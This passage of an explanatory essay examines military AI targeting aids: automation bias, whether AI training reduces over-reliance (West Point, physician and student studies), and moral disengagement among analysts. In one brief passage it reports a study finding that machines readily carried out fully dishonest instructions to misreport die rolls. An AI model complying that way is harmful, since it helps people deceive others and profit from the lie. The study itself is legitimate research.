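
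These figures support Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. But they don't rule out a reduction, since looser rules could have hidden one. To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, what it detected and what people then decided. They could then compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules.

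During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was in judging who was inside.

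## Over-reliance, and whether AI training reduces it

An analyst can know the valley detector's threshold, its trouble with muddy yards and the age of the site record, and still confirm an alert without checking any of them. Armies and hospitals hope that teaching people about AI will reduce such over-reliance. Several experiments have tested people who know a good deal about AI, but very few assigned the training at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of a course from the sort of person who takes it.

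### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as confirming that a pipe truck is a rocket launcher because the system labeled it as one. Passing over a real launcher because the system drew no box around it is an error of omission, a failure to act because no alert came.

Researchers know much more about errors of commission than errors of omission. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, and the most common measure was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. The few results on omission are discouraging. In experiments covered by the review, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm. Dratsch and colleagues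 found that inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission than experienced ones, but omissions were about equally common at every level of experience.

Complacency means watching a system too little because it usually works. Some researchers treat it as separate from automation bias, with its own causes, while others think the two overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still somewhat useful to a supervisor, because an analyst who has stopped opening last week's photographs is complacent even on a day when every alert is right, and counting that day's errors would not reveal it.

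Algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting good advice, looks like the opposite of automation bias, so it is tempting to put both on one scale and look for a healthy middle. The valley's 150 alerts show why this doesn't work. Ninety of them are launchers and 60 are trucks. Here are four invented analysts:

| | Wrong alerts confirmed | Right alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 |
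| Rejects everything | 0 of 60 | 90 of 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 of 60 | 45 of 90 |
| Reads the pictures well | 6 of 60 | 9 of 90 |

An analyst who becomes more suspicious of the machine in general moves from the top row towards the one below it, accepting fewer of the machine's mistakes but rejecting more of its correct output. An analyst who used to guess and learns to read the pictures well makes fewer errors of both kinds. Kahn and colleagues' claim that high automation bias necessarily means low algorithm aversion may be true of someone's general attitude, but an analyst who guesses does badly on both counts. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires a test of catching AI errors to also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

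*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. Teams did not take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them, and they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice in 1.7%. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice and weak teams to accept bad advice, while teams of intermediate skill struck the best balance. Giving strong and weak teams the same warning would therefore have helped one group and harmed the other.

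Some apparent over-reliance may have little to do with machines. Romeo and Conti describe three studies, one of them with 124 police officers, that found no general deference to AI. Participants accepted advice that matched their existing views and doubted advice that didn't. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports the same habit in teams. When a team had the wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. An analyst who expects launchers in the valley this week may confirm a false alert because it fits that expectation, and would perhaps have believed a colleague just as readily.

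### Why accurate systems hide their errors

A more accurate detector can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people come to trust an aid that keeps being right, check it less because checking takes effort and almost never finds anything, and get little practice at recognising its rare errors.

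This doesn't make the better detector a bad purchase. The number of errors that get past the analyst is

uncaught errors = alerts × share that are wrong × share of wrong alerts the analyst confirms

Suppose an old detector is wrong on 40% of its alerts, and the analyst confirms 20% of the wrong ones. A new detector is wrong on only 2% of its alerts, but the analyst has relaxed and confirms 70% of the wrong ones.

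| | Old detector | New detector | New detector, ten times the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong alerts | 400 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong alerts confirmed | 80 | 14 | 140 |

With the same number of alerts, the new detector is much safer, even though the analyst has become far worse at catching its mistakes. But when commanders see how good it is and use it to go through ten times as many targets, more trucks go forward than before, and the analyst is unlikely to stop them.

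A good record is also no longer evidence that the analyst is checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well, although they are only complying with it. An analyst who confirmed all 1,000 of the new detector's alerts would be right 98% of the time.

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far performance can drop when a trusted system gives wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

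| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of those mammograms right. The drop is the difference between results with good advice and results with bad advice, so it includes both the loss of helpful advice and the harm done by bad advice. Separating the two would require readings without any advice. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than that of the rare error in the table above. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that good start mattered.

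Another study in Romeo and Conti's review, by Nourani and colleagues, did vary the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A course that opens with the vendor's best demonstration may therefore encourage over-reliance before it covers the system's limitations.

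### A little knowledge

Teaching analysts about AI would be an easy remedy for over-reliance if people who knew more about AI relied on it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether they do in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit. They then saw ten test pictures, each showing a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training"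 or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right.

Afterwards, each participant got a score for AI background, from 0 to 1. It combined two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or studied about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. The researchers then estimated how often people with different scores switched after AI advice:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
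|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (the quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should. If they are right, a short introductory course could make wary analysts trust AI too much.

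The curve supports that worry less than it appears to, because it counts every switch, whether from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The group that switched 25% of the time may have been gullible or sensibly accepting corrections. A separate result measures the quality of the switches more directly. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

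The right-hand end of the curve is also based on very few people. Three-quarters of the participants had an overall score below about 0.31, and nobody had a perfect score of 1. The 16% appears to be the fitted curve's value at that perfect score. At 0.86, the highest score anyone had, the published coefficients give about 19%, roughly where the curve began. The data therefore show a modest rise in switching followed by a fall, but give little evidence that experts switch less than novices.

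Nobody in this study was taught anything, either. People who follow AI news or write programs differ from others in many ways, and a course would not necessarily make other people behave like them. There is also some evidence that knowledge does not reduce overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which users with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. That study measured how well people thought they had done, not whether they followed wrong advice, but a confident analyst may well see less need to check the advice.

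### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where everyone studies some AI and its use in war. Of 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

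| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets made this error less than half as often as the public. They made it in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public, but those rounds include ones where the advice was right and nobody could make the error. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, doubling the first pair of figures gives roughly 7.8% and 18.0%, so the adjustment changed very little. The larger figures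 are the better ones for an instructor to quote on how often people fall for wrong advice.

Even those include rounds in which nobody could be misled. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was correct. The public probably started out wrong more often and so had fewer chances to be misled. A measure that excluded these rounds might therefore show an even larger advantage for the cadets.

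The nearly equal rates in the last row are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues take them to mean that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms. But if the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 refusals would mean that they rejected right advice almost 90% of the time. More likely, the count includes people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but 516 is close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. If the count does include rounds in which the AI agreed, the figures can't show whether cadets were more or less willing than civilians to accept a correction.

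As a related limit, the researchers acknowledge that someone who doesn't switch answers may distrust the AI or may just be confident in the first answer. They also couldn't test omissions, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first getting advice.

### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presented the result as proof that training works. In the same article, Horowitz was more careful, saying that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' education is probably not typical of the military. The paper says it cannot definitively prove that training works, and this caution is justified because several other explanations fit the numbers at least as well.

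The gap could have existed before the cadets had any lessons on AI, because they were not assigned to West Point at random. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted took the survey. Cadets also expect to use this kind of system in their careers, so they have a reason to take an aircraft test seriously that a paid survey panel may not have.

The public took the survey in 2022, but the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots and their mistakes had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task hasn't changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI probably hasn't changed much either, but they also write that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. Surveying civilians in 2025 as well would have shown whether the three-year gap affected the comparison.

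The difference in skill seems the most serious rival explanation. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing when the choice is between friend and enemy. People who are guessing can't tell when advice is wrong, and they have little reason to keep their first answer when an adviser disagrees. Much of what the study counts as automation bias in the public may be due to their inability to do the task.

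The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But five questions with two possible answers each are a very rough measure of skill, since someone guessing at random would get four or five right nearly one time in five. The adjustment therefore probably left much of the difference in skill uncorrected.

AI background did not predict the error. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the scale and the public 0.25, so if knowing about AI protected the cadets, people with higher scores should have made fewer errors, other things being equal. The estimated effect was close to zero, with higher scores linked to slightly more errors. This weakens the claim that AI education made the difference, but it is not conclusive, because the AI score is also a rough measure and West Point might teach something useful that the score doesn't capture.

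One result does look like a product of good teaching. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having finished extensive testing and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the young civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Outside a laboratory, it is right to consider how well a system has been tested. In this experiment, doing so couldn't help anyone spot an error, because the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the adviser's description. The cadets also made the distinction for human advisers, so it may reflect a more general military habit of asking whether someone is qualified.

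Both groups gave their own answer before they saw any advice, an advantage the valley analyst lacks. Romeo and Conti's review reports that Agudo and colleagues found people were significantly more likely to go along with an AI's errors when they saw its suggestion first. In the valley, the box is already on the picture when the analyst opens it, so 8.3% may be too optimistic for that job, even for an analyst who went to West Point.

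### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

The cadets' AI education was spread over years of other classes, but Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested people who had all completed a specific course. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training, far more than most employers provide. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

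Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One group got the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the other got them with deliberate errors added for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

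| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point drop runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Using the advice was voluntary, and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

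The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make people immune to over-reliance. It did not measure whether the training helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. People who cite the trial as a failure of AI education would need a comparison with untrained doctors, which it did not include.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference is ambiguous in the same way as the mammogram figures. If the doctors would have scored 75% on their own, good advice raised their scores by about ten points and the flawed set left them nearly where they started. If they would have scored 85%, the good advice added nothing and the errors caused the whole drop. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know which is true. It matters less to a course designer, because in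 both cases trained people failed to correct mistakes planted for them to find.

### Cues on the screen

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried changing what trained doctors see. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained clinically significant errors in three cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for the particular recommendation. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

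The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to large. The doctors, the model and the comparison all differed from those in the earlier trial, so this result does not show that the cues recovered about half of that trial's 14 points.

The rating for each case is probably the more useful cue, although the trial tested both together and can't confirm that. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can change how much a doctor trusts the system overall, but only a case rating, such as a red light, can point to the three bad recommendations. The rating in effect gave the doctors a second opinion on the advice, which is different from teaching them to be careful. A unit with a good enough second opinion could get the same benefit for analysts who had never taken a course.

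Planted errors may make this method look more effective than it is. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models had no particular reason to share them. When a language model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a case is misleading or the medical literature is thin, other models may well make the same one and show a green light, which would be worse than showing no light. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, wrong advice ordinarily misled teams 1.7% of the time when they had started with the right answer, but the figure rose above 10% when the AIs agreed with each other.

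### When chance decides who gets the lesson

Unlike these experiments, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) compared trained people with otherwise similar untrained ones. The study randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

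The students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct advice, according to a summary on the University of Warwick's page *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The text seems to have made them more suspicious but no better at spotting wrong answers, like an analyst who starts rejecting alerts without examining the images more carefully.

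The trial tested a short text for teenagers, which is a weak form of training, so its result doesn't show that a 20-hour course for professionals would also fail. But it is evidence against the most basic kind of course, an hour of slides on what AI is and why it makes mistakes.

A two-hour workshop for younger pupils had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested it with science tasks, and AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* gives some of the figures. The 76 pupils who attended judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct than the 40 who didn't. They also asked follow-up questions more often, in 59% of cases compared with 28%. The workshop explained why language models fail, but it also taught practical steps, such as adding context to a request and questioning an unsatisfactory answer. That may be why it worked better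 than the text, though the pupils, the tasks and the length of the teaching also differed. The gains were modest, and the study measured only short-term effects.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 141 people played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, while 133 people in a control group rated theirs at 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. A course evaluated by such questionnaires could appear successful even if no one had caught an error.

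Reviews of the research are more positive about AI literacy than these trials justify. Romeo and Conti conclude that understanding what AI can and can't do reduces automation bias, and they cite two studies. One is the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, which included no training and counted good and bad switches together. The other is an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which 93 people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had been told about possible errors in the system checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. This is useful evidence for giving a specific warning shortly before the work begins, but much weaker evidence for a general education in AI.

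Other attempts in the same review had no measurable effect. Telling 92 radiologists good or bad things about AI before they read mammograms made no significant difference to their decisions, and feedback meant to correct people's level of trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations in a simulated mission with uncrewed vehicles. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that AI literacy lessons had worked only for people with certain characteristics, and that making people think before they accept advice reduces over-reliance but can lead them to reject good advice more often.

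### Skill at the task itself

Job knowledge has better support than AI training as a protection against over-reliance. Romeo and Conti consider professional experience the most important protection against automation bias. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with better diagnostic skills or specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI recommendations. In another study, people with no background in lending who were given some knowledge of the field relied less on wrong predictions about loans. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right, although these figures again include both good and bad switches.

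This makes sense, because an analyst who can tell launch tubes from irrigation pipe can check the label on the screen, while one who has only learned that AI makes mistakes has to guess which alerts are wrong. Most of this evidence compares people who already differed in experience, so it shares a weakness with the West Point study. But it comes from several kinds of work and mostly agrees, and in the lending study the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves. A unit with 20 hours for training would probably do better to use most of them on reading pictures of farm vehicles, including ones the detector gets wrong, than on AI in general.

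Subject expertise seems to offer only limited protection against over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the questions the AI would get wrong. When they saw the AI's wrong answers, the tutors resisted them better, but they still got 66% of those questions wrong, compared with 76% for the public.

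## Moral disengagement, and what training can do about it

An analyst who is good at telling launch tubes from irrigation pipe can still come to feel that the answer is someone else's responsibility. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this process moral disengagement. In his theory, most people have moral standards but feel bad about breaking them only if something triggers the feeling. People can therefore take part in harm and keep their standards, as long as they think about what they are doing in a way that doesn't trigger it. *Selective moral disengagement* (2002) describes how they can reinterpret the act, their own part in it, its effects, and the people it harms.

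The theory has eight mechanisms, which *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* illustrates with examples from war. The last column contains invented examples of the valley analyst's thoughts.

| Mechanism | How it works | What the analyst might think |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Harm serves a good cause | "Every launcher we destroy saves a village" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Mild words replace plain ones | "I closed out 40 tracks today" |
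| Advantageous comparison | Something else was worse | "They used to shell the whole valley" |
| Displacement of responsibility | An authority decided | "The system nominated it" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many people decided | "Three more people look at it after me" |
| Disregard of consequences | The effects are small or out of sight | "I only label pictures" |
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than people | "It was a 0.83" |
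| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | "Nobody innocent parks there at night" |

The classic case of displacement of responsibility is the person who says they were only following orders. Software can't give orders, but rejecting its alert can feel like contradicting the commander who chose the software and the officer who is waiting for the alert and may expect the analyst to confirm it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warned designers of military systems that accountability could erode if software weakens the user's sense of moral agency.

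Several of the thoughts in the table could be true. Destroying a launcher may well save a village, and three more people may really look at the target. Critics of Bandura have made this point in different ways. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, use the example of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret US files. Some people call him a hero and others call him disloyal. Someone who breaks a general rule may have weighed it against another principle, and calling that disengagement assumes they weighed it wrongly.

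Bandura (2017) applied the theory to drone crews in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*. Lee (2017) objected in *Drone crews and moral engagement* that Bandura had assumed an illegitimate use of force, although some crews fly in recognised wars under humanitarian law. Bandura (2017) replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* that he had not questioned whether drone warfare was legitimate. He thought that people in war engage their morals in the mission and disengage them from the killing it requires.

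An instructor can avoid most of this dispute by asking whether a thought would be just as comforting if the truck were carrying pipe. "The system nominated it" and "every launcher we destroy saves a village" would both be just as comforting. The second is a reason to strike launchers, but it isn't evidence that this truck is one.

### Related problems that need different remedies

Writers on military AI use several terms for what can go wrong between a person, a machine and a harmful decision.

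| Term | The problem | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The analyst trusts the advice more than it deserves | The analyst confirms a pipe truck without opening last week's photograph |
| Moral disengagement | The analyst does not feel self-censure about the decision | "The system nominated it" |
| Moral deskilling | The analyst loses moral judgment through lack of practice | After two years of confirming labels, the analyst no longer notices a washing line beside the target |
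| Moral injury | The analyst suffers lasting distress over something that violated their values | The analyst learns that a farmer died and can't get over it |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody can fairly take the blame | The model failed in a way that neither its makers nor its users could foresee |
| Moral crumple zone | Someone with little control takes the blame | An inquiry faults the analyst for a ten-second check on a schedule that a commander set |

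People can rely too much on an automated aid without any moral failing. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of the students with a monitoring aid. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always right. Nobody could be harmed in this task, so the students had nothing to feel guilty about. If analysts confirm wrong alerts, their unit can't conclude from that alone that they have stopped caring.

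In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor described moral deskilling, in which people lose their skill at moral judgment because they don't use it. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, add in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that this can happen even when the AI makes decisions more accurate, because officers who keep deferring to it get less practice at deliberating. They also think that officers who habitually ignore a useful tool lack prudence. They base their argument on Aristotle's account of how habits form character, and nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling in analysts.

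The idea of a responsibility gap comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how institutions may instead blame the nearest human operator, who then shields the technology from blame much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. The two problems can occur together, since an organisation that can't say who was responsible has an obvious reason to blame the operator.

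Disengagement can also lead to over-reliance. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe "moral buffering", a tendency to defer to a machine because doing so spares people guilt if things go wrong. They add that the buffer can protect people from distress that might develop into moral injury. A course that removes this buffer may therefore improve decisions but harm some analysts.

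### A careful analyst who feels nothing

Suppose an analyst opens every photograph, checks every site record and rejects pipe trucks as reliably as anyone in the unit. After a strike, a friend asks what part the analyst played. The analyst replies, "None. The system found the vehicle, the officer gave the order, and somebody had to check the tubes."

The problem here is easy to miss, because the farmers are no worse off and the analyst would pass any test of over-reliance. A detached analyst may also sleep better and stay in the job longer than one who agonises over every alert.

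The detachment matters when the procedure doesn't cover something relevant to the strike. Suppose the tubes really are launch tubes, but there is washing on a line next to the truck and a child's bicycle by the shed. The analyst's checklist is only for identifying launchers. An analyst who feels partly responsible for the strike has a reason to mention the bicycle anyway, unlike one who thinks their job ended with identifying the tubes. Similarly, if a commander cuts the time for each alert from two minutes to twenty seconds, an analyst who expects to answer for the result has a reason to object.

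This prediction could be wrong, because a professional habit of reporting anything odd might work as well as a feeling of responsibility. A course can't work on the feeling directly, but it can give trainees pictures with a bicycle in them and see who reports it.

Conversely, an analyst may feel deeply responsible and still confirm a pipe truck because they can't tell the tubes apart, and more guilt would not help.

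### Whether AI advice promotes disengagement

The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. Analysts give weight to the system's advice.
2. Sharing a decision with a system makes them feel less responsible for it.
3. People who feel less responsible check less and object less.
4. The harm that results is greater than the harm the advice prevents.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that optimists and pessimists about military AI both take the first premise for granted. They tested it in 2024 on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee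 could shoot with a mouse click or let the clip run out. The right decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon and nobody else. Some clips carried text labels made to look like the output of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. The labels made no difference, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees to make the labels more useful.

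| Decisions that were correct | Clear footage | Degraded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give these figures for one of two sets of clips, but the figures average out to the overall rate for both sets, so they probably cover both.) The labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the analyses.

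In one set of clips the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. When the footage was clear and a stranger in military clothing was wrongly labelled, trainees had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly if the stranger held a rifle, but only 32% if the stranger held the camera, so the typical trainee shot an unarmed person about two times in three. The published coefficients imply that a correct label would have raised the 32% only to about 35%. The researchers suggest that trainees hesitated to fire, citing success rates of 96.1% for decisions to withhold fire and 68.9% for decisions to shoot. But their chart sorts decisions by what the trainees did, so the figures more likely mean that 31% of the shots were mistakes.

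These experiments are weak evidence that analysts will ignore AI. The labels were wrong as often as they were right, so trainees had no reason to trust them. The researchers suggest that future tests use labels that are right 80% of the time. The briefing had also warned that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped believing the system after its first error. The degraded-footage group was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers recorded trainees' actions and confidence, but did not measure whether trainees felt less responsible.

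*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with the opposite result. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark. They identified it as an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

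Random advice can lower accuracy. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time, the robot disagrees half the time, and they give in 60% of the time when it does. They reverse 30 of every 100 answers. Of those, 21 were right and nine were wrong, so their accuracy falls from 70% to 58%.

The main difference from the Australian experiments may be what people could see. The Australian trainees could see the stranger for up to 20 seconds, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a picture and so had little evidence to weigh against the robot's assessment. This fits the Australian trainees' reports that labels influenced them more when the footage was degraded. The valley analyst is somewhere in between, because the picture stays on the screen but may be too blurred to be conclusive. The first premise therefore probably holds for the hard alerts, which are the ones that need an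 analyst. However, neither team measured disengagement, and a person who gives in to a robot may still feel fully responsible.

A different kind of experiment supports the second premise, that sharing a decision makes it feel less like one's own. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75% were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report it for them. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set the machine a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie.

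The experiment fits a commander better than an analyst. Its participants gave a machine instructions and kept the money, while an analyst receives a machine's suggestion and gains nothing from a false one. A commander who tells the staff to "find more targets", or lowers the threshold without asking what the extra alerts will contain, can get a result they would not have ordered explicitly. This can also happen without a machine. Köbis and colleagues found that people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, though the machines were far more likely to obey a fully dishonest instruction.

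The best evidence for the third premise comes from pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which automated aids sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the aids more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link in students. But the link may not be causal, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. When the researchers tried to impose accountability on the pilots, the attempt made no significant difference.

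An organisation can also cause careless checking without changing how people feel. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn review into routine acceptance, which is then rational for the reviewer. An analyst with an hour to clear 150 alerts may feel terrible about every one and still check them carelessly.

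The optimists have most to say about the fourth premise. Dobos and colleagues set out the optimists' case that better identification could reduce unintended civilian deaths, that faster analysis could let commanders apply the law at the pace of modern war, and that soldiers behave better when they have proper support. Their example of poor support is the under-equipped Dutch force assigned to protect civilians at Srebrenica. Software can also draw attention to a moral question that a tired person would miss, for example by outlining a school on the map.

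The students in Skitka's experiment who had the aid made many more errors of the kinds described above, but they still responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Like the more accurate detector in the valley, the aid made people less vigilant but still improved the result. Whether that also holds for targeting depends on which errors the aid adds and which it removes. Missing a gauge does little harm, but if an aid leads a unit to catch five more launchers and kill one more family, the result is not obviously better.

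### What soldiers said about Lavender

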